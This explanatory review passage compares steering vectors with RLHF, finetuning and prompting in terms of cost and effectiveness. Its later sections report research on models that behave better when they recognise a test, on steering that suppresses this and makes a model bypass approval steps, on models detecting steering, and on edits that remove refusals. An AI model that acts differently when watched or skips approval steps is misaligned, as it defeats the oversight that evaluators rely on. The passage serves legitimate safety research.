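| Attribute-conditioned SFT | Thousands of scored responses | Finetuning of two models | A line of scores in the prompt | Weights to train, text to use | Finetune the chatbot again |
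| Contrast-based vector | One to about 1,000 pairs per behaviour | None, only running the model on the pairs | An addition per token | Activations | Recompute the vector, choose layer and strength again |
| Preference-trained vector | Usually 72 to several hundred pairs per behaviour | Gradient descent on one vector | An addition per token | Activations and gradients | Train the vector and search for settings again |
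| Prompting | None, or a few examples | None | More tokens to read | Text | Test the prompt again |

### Data

Human ratings are a major expense for RLHF and attribute-conditioned SFT. About 1,000 annotators worked on the 10,681 pairs of responses in *HelpSteer2*. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 at first. The researchers raised it to 0.791 by clarifying the guidelines, removing unreliable annotators and dropping disputed responses. They and their contractor discarded about half of all the ratings in the process. At three ratings each, the 21,362 remaining responses have about 64,000 ratings, so the annotators probably produced around 128,000.

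Dong and colleagues argue that new data can cost less to collect for SteerLM than for RLHF. The HelpSteer2 ratings don't suggest a large saving, since each reliable score took several people and the same ratings work for both methods. Still, HelpSteer2 is a small preference dataset compared with the more than one million comparisons Meta used for Llama 2. HelpSteer2 is also free for commercial use, so developers only have to pay for ratings if they want other attributes, such as sarcasm.

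Steering vectors need much less data for each behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained each RePS vector on 72 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini write the responses containing the concept, so they needed no human raters. The Gemini vectors used 256 existing TruthfulQA questions. However, each of these numbers is for one behaviour, while HelpSteer2 covers the general quality of answers. At 72 pairs per concept, 500 concepts need 36,000 pairs. Some vectors also use far more data, such as the warmth vector in the four-week trial, which used nearly 16,000 pairs.

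### Memory and training

Training with Adam, the standard optimiser, usually takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen model takes only 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies these figures to models with 70 billion parameters.

| Training method | Models in memory | Approximate memory |
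|---|---|---|
| PPO | Two in training, two frozen | 2,520 GB |
| DPO | One in training, one frozen | 1,260 GB |
| SFT, with or without scores | One in training | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA or preference-trained vector | One frozen, plus a small trained part | A little over 140 GB |
| Contrast-based vector | One frozen | 140 GB |

These estimates leave out the activations that training must store. PPO can use less memory if the reward model and critic are smaller, or if the software moves idle models out of GPU memory. Most of a steering vector's memory savings come from freezing the model's weights, which a LoRA also does. A LoRA trained with DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching the LoRA off gives the reference model.

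Dong and colleagues trained SteerLM's attribute prediction model and chatbot on 128 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. By the same calculation, full finetuning of their 43-billion-parameter model needs about 690 GB of memory, or nine of these GPUs, so the other 119 mainly made training faster. They acknowledge that finetuning all the weights of two models takes more computing resources than LoRA, but attribute-conditioned SFT also works with LoRA.

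SteerLM saves time over PPO mainly because its central step doesn't require generating new responses. Generation is slow because the GPU has to reread the model's weights from memory for every token, and it took two-thirds of the time for each step in NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter PPO run. SteerLM 2.0 loses this advantage because it generates new responses in every round.

A contrast-based vector needs only one pass through the model per example and no gradients. Training a RePS vector took 5 to 8 minutes per concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* puts the compute for ReFT-r1, the trained vector from AxBench, at about 666 trillion operations per concept. A model with 2 billion parameters uses about as much compute to process 170,000 tokens.

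Trained vectors also have very few parameters. The Gemini researchers calculated that in a 50-layer model, a LoRA of a common size has about 12,800 times as many parameters as a steering vector. But the LoRA that slightly outperformed their vector had a rank of only 1. If it changed one square matrix in each of 50 layers, it would have about 100 times as many parameters as the vector.

The difference in size matters mainly when every user has a personal version. With activations of 4,096 numbers, stored at 2 bytes each, a steering vector takes 8 KB, and a LoRA 12,800 times as large takes 105 MB. Both are small next to the model, but a million vectors would take about 8 GB, while a million LoRAs would take 105 TB.

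### The search for good settings

The training time for one vector doesn't include the search for settings that produce a good one. Wu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings, made up of two batch sizes, two learning rates, three lengths of training and two dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off part of the calculation during training). They tried each combination at three layers in the Gemma 2 models and seven in the Gemma 3 models. Each method and training objective therefore took 72 runs for Gemma 2 or 168 for Gemma 3. The whole project took about 1,000 runs.

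To save time, they judged the settings on only three concepts. If each run trained a vector for all three, the search on a Gemma 3 model trained 504 vectors to find settings for the 100 vectors in the main test. A developer who needs hundreds of vectors can use one search for all of them, but for a single vector the search takes far more compute than the final training.

Each concept then needs its own steering strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests, so they generated and scored 70 answers for each concept. Contrast-based vectors don't require the search over training settings, but developers still have to choose a layer and a strength.

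RLHF also requires a search, with fewer runs that each take much more compute. *HelpSteer2* considered five learning rates and five KL penalties for PPO, or up to 25 combinations, with a 70-billion-parameter model. For the first round of DPO, it considered four learning rates and two penalties. Good prompts also take work to find. *Beyond Steering Vector* points out that speed tests don't include the work of having a more capable model write the prompts, as AxBench did.

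### The cost of running a vector or a prompt

In theory, running a model with a steering vector adds almost no computation. Llama 2 7B does about 13 billion operations per token. Adding an already scaled vector at one layer takes 4,096 more, an increase of 0.00003%.

Bao and colleagues compare this with a 100-token instruction placed before a 20-token request. The instruction accounts for about 84% of the computation for reading the input, but adds only 0.41% to the computation for each token of the answer. For a 128-token answer, total computation rises by about two-thirds. Response time rises by a smaller proportion, because GPUs process input tokens in parallel but generate output tokens one at a time. Serving software can also process a shared instruction once and reuse the result for every user.

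A prompt also takes up memory, because the model stores vectors for every earlier token in the KV cache. For 100 tokens, Llama 2 7B needs about 52 MB at 2 bytes per number, compared with 8 KB for a steering vector. But the prompt's share of the cache shrinks as the conversation grows, from 2.4% at 4,096 tokens to 0.6% at 16,384. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) therefore advises researchers not to present steering as efficient without stating the context length. Wu, the first author of both AxBench and the RePS paper, considers robustness to override attempts a better argument for vectors.

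In practice, applying a steering vector slows generation much more than its arithmetic alone would. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) measured about 15 milliseconds per token with activation steering on an H100 GPU and about 10 without it. *OrigaMI* (2026) reports that steering a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens, two popular research tools.

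This delay comes mostly from how the research tools add the vector, not from the addition itself. Fast serving software records the model's sequence of GPU operations as a CUDA graph and replays it, so the CPU doesn't have to launch each operation separately. The research tools insert their own code into the model, which breaks the recording.

Better software removes most of the slowdown. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) adds steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. Its tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

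| Steering | One request at a time (tokens per second) | Many requests together (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 58.6 (−14%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
| All 28 layers | 56.8 (−16%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 52.3 (−23%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

The loss is probably smaller in a larger model, because each token already takes longer. Xu and colleagues also report that their software is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two older steering tools. Much of that difference probably comes from vLLM itself, because the older tools run on the slower Transformers library.

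### Many users in one batch

A server normally processes tokens from many requests together. If one user wants a warm answer, another a formal one and a third no steering, the software has to add a different vector, or none, to each user's tokens. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents a steering plug-in for vLLM, calls this a core challenge. At every step, the plug-in checks where each request's tokens begin and end, then applies each steering vector only to the tokens of the request that asked for it.

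LoRAs create a similar problem. Developers can merge a LoRA into the model's weights, which eliminates its extra computation, but then it applies to every request. To serve several LoRAs at once, the software has to keep them separate and do extra calculations for each token. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA adds about 0.4% to the computation, not counting software overhead.

Attribute-conditioned SFT is easier to serve because all users share one set of weights, and each user's settings are a line of text of perhaps a few dozen tokens. Ordinary serving software can handle this.

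### Software support and access

In November 2026, vLLM still needed an add-on for steering. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from IBM that lets users set the vector, layers and strength for each request. The add-on keeps the CUDA graphs, and the paper reports only a "small decoding overhead", without giving a figure. The paper also says that vLLM alone can't read activations. This may be out of date, because the vLLM documentation now lists a feature for extracting them, but steering requires changing them.

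Support for large models has also improved. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source steering libraries did not yet handle models split across many GPUs. *vLLM-Lens* does, and its developers ran it on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, but only to read activations. The fastest software can lack features. According to *OrigaMI*, the CUDA-graph version of EasySteer doesn't support conditional steering.

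Steering software doesn't help customers of a closed model, because they can't access the activations unless the company offers steering itself. Attribute-conditioned SFT needs less access, because its training data is ordinary prompts and responses. A finetuning service that accepts these would be enough, and people can use the finished model through text alone.

### What has to be redone for a new model

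A steering vector is specific to the model that produced it. It may still work on a closely related model, as the BiPO vector did on Vicuna, but a new base model requires a new vector and another search for the layer and strength. The training pairs are easier to reuse, though developers using RePS may want to replace the ordinary responses in them, because RePS takes those from the model being steered.

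In attribute-conditioned SFT, the attribute prediction model takes text as input, not activations, so developers can keep it when they replace the chatbot's base model and only have to finetune the new chatbot. An RLHF reward model is reusable for the same reason, but developers have to repeat the reinforcement learning. The ratings used in both methods eventually become outdated. *HelpSteer2* replaced its predecessor after only about half a year, partly because newer models wrote better responses.

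Prompts are the easiest to carry over, but they need retesting too. After the Gemini update, the team that had preferred steering to a system prompt changed its mind. Developers have to check both that a vector still works and that it is still better than a prompt. The software also needs upkeep. In its comparison of tools, *vLLM-Lens* reports that the vLLM version of NNsight worked with only one release of vLLM.

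### Rating the methods

*From Weights to Activations*, a 2026 paper that treats steering as a way to adapt models, alongside finetuning and prompting, rates these methods on eight criteria. A plus means studies commonly show a strength, a minus means there is a known limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or limited.

| Criterion | Prompting | RLHF and full finetuning | LoRA | Contrast-based vectors | Trained steering |
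|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation to new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| Computing cost | + | − | + | + | 0 |
| Data needed | + | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| Ease of combining | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + |

The ratings for computing and data broadly agree with the figures above. Others depend more on judgement, and the paper calls them "indicative rather than definitive" because they come from reading earlier studies. Contrast-based vectors get a plus for reliability on inputs similar to those used to build them, but Braun and colleagues found that steering on such inputs had the wrong effect for about a third of the questions. The plus for specificity is based on small losses in MMLU scores, which don't capture the changes in social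 behaviour and political views found in other tests.

The ratings for trained steering are based mostly on LoReFT, which trains small matrices, so they are weak evidence about vectors trained with BiPO or RePS. The paper also rates steering zero for ease of use, although its main text says there is too little research for a structured evaluation.

RLHF gets a minus for reversibility on the grounds that undoing it requires retraining from the base model. But a developer who kept the earlier weights can reload them, though they can't easily switch between the two versions for each request. Attribute-conditioned SFT isn't rated separately. It would share finetuning's low ratings for computing and data, but users can change the attribute settings with every request.

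## Steering and RLHF used together

Most of the steering experiments above started from chat models that had already been post-trained, so they tested steering as a supplement to RLHF or DPO. Experiments on base models come closer to testing whether steering could replace that training.

### Steering base models

Some early experiments used base models, including LLaMA 7B and GPT-J, but they aimed at truthful answers or simple word tasks. The closest test of steering as a replacement for RLHF is in mathematics. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) added one trainable vector after every layer, froze all the model's weights and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it gave the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise, and training made the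 rewarded solutions more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The researchers trained each model on problems from the same dataset. The first three models are base models.

| Model | Test | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
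| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

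In the base models, the vectors achieved at least 80% of the improvement from training all the weights, and in one case exceeded it. A LoRA did slightly better than the vectors in all six base-model comparisons. The starting scores near zero probably exaggerate the gains, because a base model that solves a problem but doesn't put the answer in a box gets no credit.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens skills the base model already has. Training their vectors still required reinforcement learning, with sampled answers and a reward, so the vectors replaced only the changes to the weights. Checking a maths answer is also easier than judging whether a response is helpful.

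A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the last-layer vector acted mainly on the first token of the answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Part of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to start a worked solution.

Post-training also seems to make models easier to steer. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examined how models choose among tools, the outside programs they can call. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the correct tool's name for only 10% of requests, but the researchers could identify the correct tool from the model's final activations for 82%. In instruction-tuned models, the steering directions matched the output vector of the tool's name 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely as in base models. A base model may thus represent the right behaviour without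 producing it, which is a problem for replacing post-training with steering.

### Building a vector into the weights

A developer who wants the same steering on every request doesn't need special software. Each feed-forward part of a transformer ends by multiplying a vector $z$ by a matrix $W$, and in some models it then adds a fixed vector $b$, called a bias. A constant steering vector can become part of this bias:

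$$h + Wz + b + \alpha v = h + Wz + (b + \alpha v)$$

Llama and many other models have no bias at this point in the network, so developers would have to add one. The change is also less flexible than ordinary steering. It affects every token, including those in the user's prompt, which CAA doesn't steer, and users can't change its strength.

Two related edits fit into the existing matrices. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, they are

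$$W' = W - a\,dd^\top W \qquad \text{and} \qquad W' = W + a\,dd^\top W$$

The first edit reduces the component of the matrix's output along $d$, and removes it completely when $a = 1$. The second amplifies it. Suppose $d = (0, 1)$ and the matrix normally outputs $(3, 2)$. Removal gives $(3, 0)$, and amplification with $a = 0.5$ gives $(3, 3)$. If the original output were $(3, 0)$, amplification would change nothing, whereas a constant vector would still add the behaviour.

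Developers often finetune a model again after someone has edited it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two edits remain after this further training. They used removal to stop five chat models from refusing harmful requests, and amplification to make the models' brief answers even shorter. They then trained all the weights of each edited model, either with SFT on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, or with PPO on prompts from HH-RLHF.

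| Model | Refusal rate: original / edited / after SFT / after RLHF | Answer length in tokens: original / edited / after SFT / after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% / 8% / 63% / 8% | 82 / 53 / 53 / 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% / 1% / 51% / 1% | 170 / 85 / 70 / 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% / 4% / 45% / 3% | 130 / 76 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 99% / 12% / 86% / 14% | 31 / 17 / 27 / 15 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% / 4% / 62% / 10% | 127 / 72 / 128 / 75 |

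Glass and colleagues measure how much of the steering remains by dividing the remaining change by the original one. For refusals in Llama 3.2 3B after SFT, this is

$$\frac{97 - 63}{97 - 8} = 0.38$$

On average, 31% of the effect on refusals survived SFT and 98% survived RLHF. For the effect on brevity, the averages were 73% and 103%, where a figure above 100% means the answers became even shorter. RLHF alone does not explain the short answers, because after the same training, unedited models averaged 96 tokens per answer and edited models averaged 59.

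Only about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples were refusals, but they were enough to restore much of the refusal behaviour. Little in the dataset worked against brevity. PPO may have left the first edit intact because it trains on the model's own answers, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward. But the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF generally preserves earlier edits better than SFT.

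SOLAR may have kept some of its steering after SFT, although it seems to have lost all of it because the edited model's refusal rate of 62% is close to the unedited model's 60% before SFT. The same SFT raised the unedited model's rate to 79%, so the 62% could still include some effect of the edit.

Finetuning restored the behaviour but, across 20 runs, reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights. The models must have learned to refuse by another route, so checking the weights won't confirm that steering still works, and developers have to test the behaviour again. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, because developers can recompute the vector after each round of finetuning. They did not test a constant vector stored as a bias, so it is unknown whether one would survive finetuning.

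### The debate over what vectors add

Even if a steering vector can't replace RLHF, it may still improve a model trained with it. Alex Turner, who later led the Gemini experiments, predicted in 2023 that steering would bring gains on top of both prompting and finetuning. He argued that finetuning on a two-option question has little left to teach a model that already favors the desired answer. If the model gives the desired letter a probability $p$, the training signal on that letter's log-odds has size $1 - p$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. CAA can still compare the activations for the two letters, and it weights every question equally.

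Turner, Panickssery and others tested finetuning and steering together on Llama 2 7B Chat. They finetuned one layer so that the model chose the letter of either the sycophantic or the non-sycophantic answer to multiple-choice questions, then added or subtracted a sycophancy vector built from the same questions. Claude 2 judged how many of the model's written answers were sycophantic.

| Finetuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
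|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Combining the two methods clearly worked better than using either alone for increasing sycophancy, but not for reducing it, which is what developers want. Finetuning alone had already lowered the rate to 2%, which left almost no room for improvement. The test also used a narrow kind of finetuning, on single letters and in one layer. Ryan Greenblatt suspected that Meta had not trained Llama against obvious sycophancy. Other readers suggested that DPO on the same pairs might provide the same advantage as the vector.

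A broader reply to Turner starts with online RLHF, in which developers keep collecting judgements of the current model's answers and training on them. Done well, this should already make the average answer look very good to the people who judge it. That leaves two problems for a new method to solve: reinforcement learning may never find the best behaviour, or the judgements may be wrong. Anyone who proposes steering should therefore say which problem it solves, and whether they expect it to need fewer examples or to generalise better from cases that people can judge to cases they can't.

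Later evidence favours this reply. Adding a vector to a LoRA raised accuracy by about a point on one version of Gemini and not at all on the next. In Stickland and colleagues' jailbreak tests, a weak vector with KL-then-steer did only slightly better than DPO. Steering has worked better alongside prompts, as when Heyman and Vandeputte used both to enforce formatting instructions. None of these experiments used online RLHF, which would probably be harder to improve on.

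Adding steering to RLHF is more promising in the two situations where RLHF fails. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that appears in the sampled answers. If a good behaviour appears in one answer in a thousand and the model writes eight answers to each prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts will produce an example to reward. A steering vector that raised the behaviour's frequency to 20% would increase that share to 83%. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering to aid reinforcement learning in this way, adding vectors during training to make the sampled behaviour more varied. The aim is for the behaviour to last in the trained model.

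### Steering during finetuning

A model that learns faulty training data well will learn the faults too. Preventative steering, which Anthropic's persona vector paper introduced in 2025, is meant to avoid this. If the data might make a model sycophantic, developers add the sycophancy vector at every token during finetuning and remove it once training ends. Because the vector already pushes the model towards sycophancy, finetuning doesn't have to change the weights as much to fit the data.

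As a simple example, let $a$ be the amount of the trait that comes from the model's own weights and $\varepsilon$ the amount that the vector adds. Suppose a total of 1 fits the data best. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + \varepsilon - 1)^2$, and training changes only $a$, which starts at 0.

| Strength $\varepsilon$ | Loss at the start | Effect of training on $a$ | Trait left after removing the vector |
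|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Raises it | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Lowers it | −1 |

At a strength of 2, the vector adds more of the trait than fitting the data requires. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the trait, so the model ends up with less of it than it had before training.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an independent test. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with a LoRA on malicious advice, such as how to manipulate someone into dependence. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how evil the model's answers to other questions were, from 0 to 100. Without preventative steering, the model scored 91.7. Steering at one layer lowered this to 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. On milder data, a strength of 2 reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

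As in the calculation, the loss was lowest at a moderate strength of 0.75, and at a strength of 2 it was higher than without the vector. The training signal along the evil direction also changed sign, from increasing the trait to reducing it. This sign change explains only part of the protection. In a shorter run, removing the signal along the evil direction raised the evil score of a model trained with preventative steering from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the score of about 90 without protection.

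Inoculation prompting, the method that kept GPT-4.1 from answering in Spanish, offers similar protection without access to activations. Rotating among three prompts lowered the score on the malicious data from 91.7 to 31.6, about the same as a vector at strength 2. The vector was much better at removing a trait the model already had. When Grant and colleagues took an already evil model and trained it further on the same data, preventative steering reduced the score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while the prompts reduced it by less than one point.

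Their tests of six traits and four models gave mixed results. On Qwen 3 4B, preventative steering cut the score for talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5, but cut the hallucination score only from 99.2 to 98.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the evil score was still 55.8 with the vector, compared with 0.9 with inoculation prompts.

The vector can also stop a model from learning things it should learn. When Grant and colleagues put all the malicious answers in capital letters, the unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. With preventative steering at a strength of 2, this fell to 50.8%, and higher strengths blocked the capitals almost entirely. Inoculation prompts had a similar side effect.

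*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* measured this cost on a more practical task. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. Learning new facts can also teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Ordinary finetuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but made the model hallucinate more. Both preventative steering and ordinary steering after training brought hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering but only 37% with ordinary steering, which also lowered MMLU scores.

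These results for hallucination are much better than those of Grant and colleagues, possibly because the persona vector researchers steered every layer instead of just one. They also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, which lowered sycophancy and hallucination to nearly zero with a negligible effect on MMLU. However, MMLU wouldn't show whether the model had learned less from the data.

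*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods in nine experiments, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods. The paper's own method trains a LoRA on the unwanted trait, attaches it during finetuning and then discards it. This method did better on average, though with wide confidence intervals.

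Three of the experiments used traits that a prompt couldn't reliably produce: writing in a cipher, hate speech that the model would normally refuse to write, and sycophancy in a base model. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these three, while preventative steering worked in two of them. Preventing traits that prompts can't reliably produce is a better-defined use for vectors than providing general gains on top of finetuning. However, all these experiments used SFT, so they don't show how well preventative steering would work during RLHF.

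### Steering in safety tests

Human judgements can also be wrong because a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would with ordinary users. High ratings are then poor evidence of how it will behave after release. A vector that suppresses the model's awareness of being tested could reveal this difference in behaviour.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests whether this works on a model deliberately given this fault. The researchers trained the model on documents stating that it used Python type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program expects, during tests but not after deployment. The documents also described a cue that always meant a test. After further training, the model wrote more type hints in tests. A steering vector made it act as if deployed even when the cue was present. The researchers had built the vector from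 the original model, before adding the fault, so evaluators may be able to use an earlier version of a model to test a later one.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a less favourable result with another specially trained model. Steering vectors did not work as well as a sentence in the system prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation. The sentence reduced the test-only behaviour almost to zero, though a more suspicious model might not believe it.

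Anthropic has used steering this way on its own models since at least 2025. In its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised by the researcher Tim Hua, suppressing evaluation awareness sometimes led to more misaligned answers. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were similar but hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conversations than in tests, or asking whether a request is a test may be one way it recognises misuse. If the second explanation is right, steering would remove a safeguard that the model also has after release.

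Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes the method in more detail. The researchers built three vectors from contrasting prompts. For one, they compared descriptions of an AI that behaves differently when observed with descriptions of one that doesn't. They subtracted each vector at every layer, weakly enough that the quality of the text barely changed. Another model then tested Mythos 5 in 200 scenarios, chosen partly because Mythos 5's output had often described them as looking like tests.

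Subtracting the vector for behaving differently when observed made such remarks less common and misaligned behaviour more common. The model became more likely to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify and to bypass steps that required approval. It often noted the problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects.

The researchers also subtracted five unrelated control vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount, although they did not consistently reduce remarks about being tested. Part of the increase in misalignment may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the vector represents. A team at the UK AI Security Institute that replicated the method had the same problem, according to gentic.news. In a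 scenario testing whether a model will resort to blackmail, the team's control vectors had effects as large as those of the evaluation-awareness vectors.

Future models may also detect steering. Fonseca Rivera's *Steering Awareness* (2025) finetuned seven chat models to detect added vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of them, named the concept in 71.2% of cases and raised no false alarms. Detection failed for vectors unlike those in the training data. Although these models were trained for the task, the results show that evaluators can't assume a model is unable to detect steering.

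### Steering in released models

The clearest documented use of steering in a commercial product was Anthropic's attempt to limit how much Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, would help with developing competing frontier models. The original system card listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users would get worse answers without being told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

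Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Within two days, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with one that sends such requests to an Opus model and, in its apps, notifies the user. The revised card adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model, though the released version did not increase signs of distress. The original card listed three possible methods, so steering vectors may never have affected a customer's answers.

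There is no clear public record of a commercial chatbot relying on steering vectors for its everyday behaviour, although a company could use them without disclosing it. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic attributes the model's character to "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" and mentions hiring workers to choose between responses.
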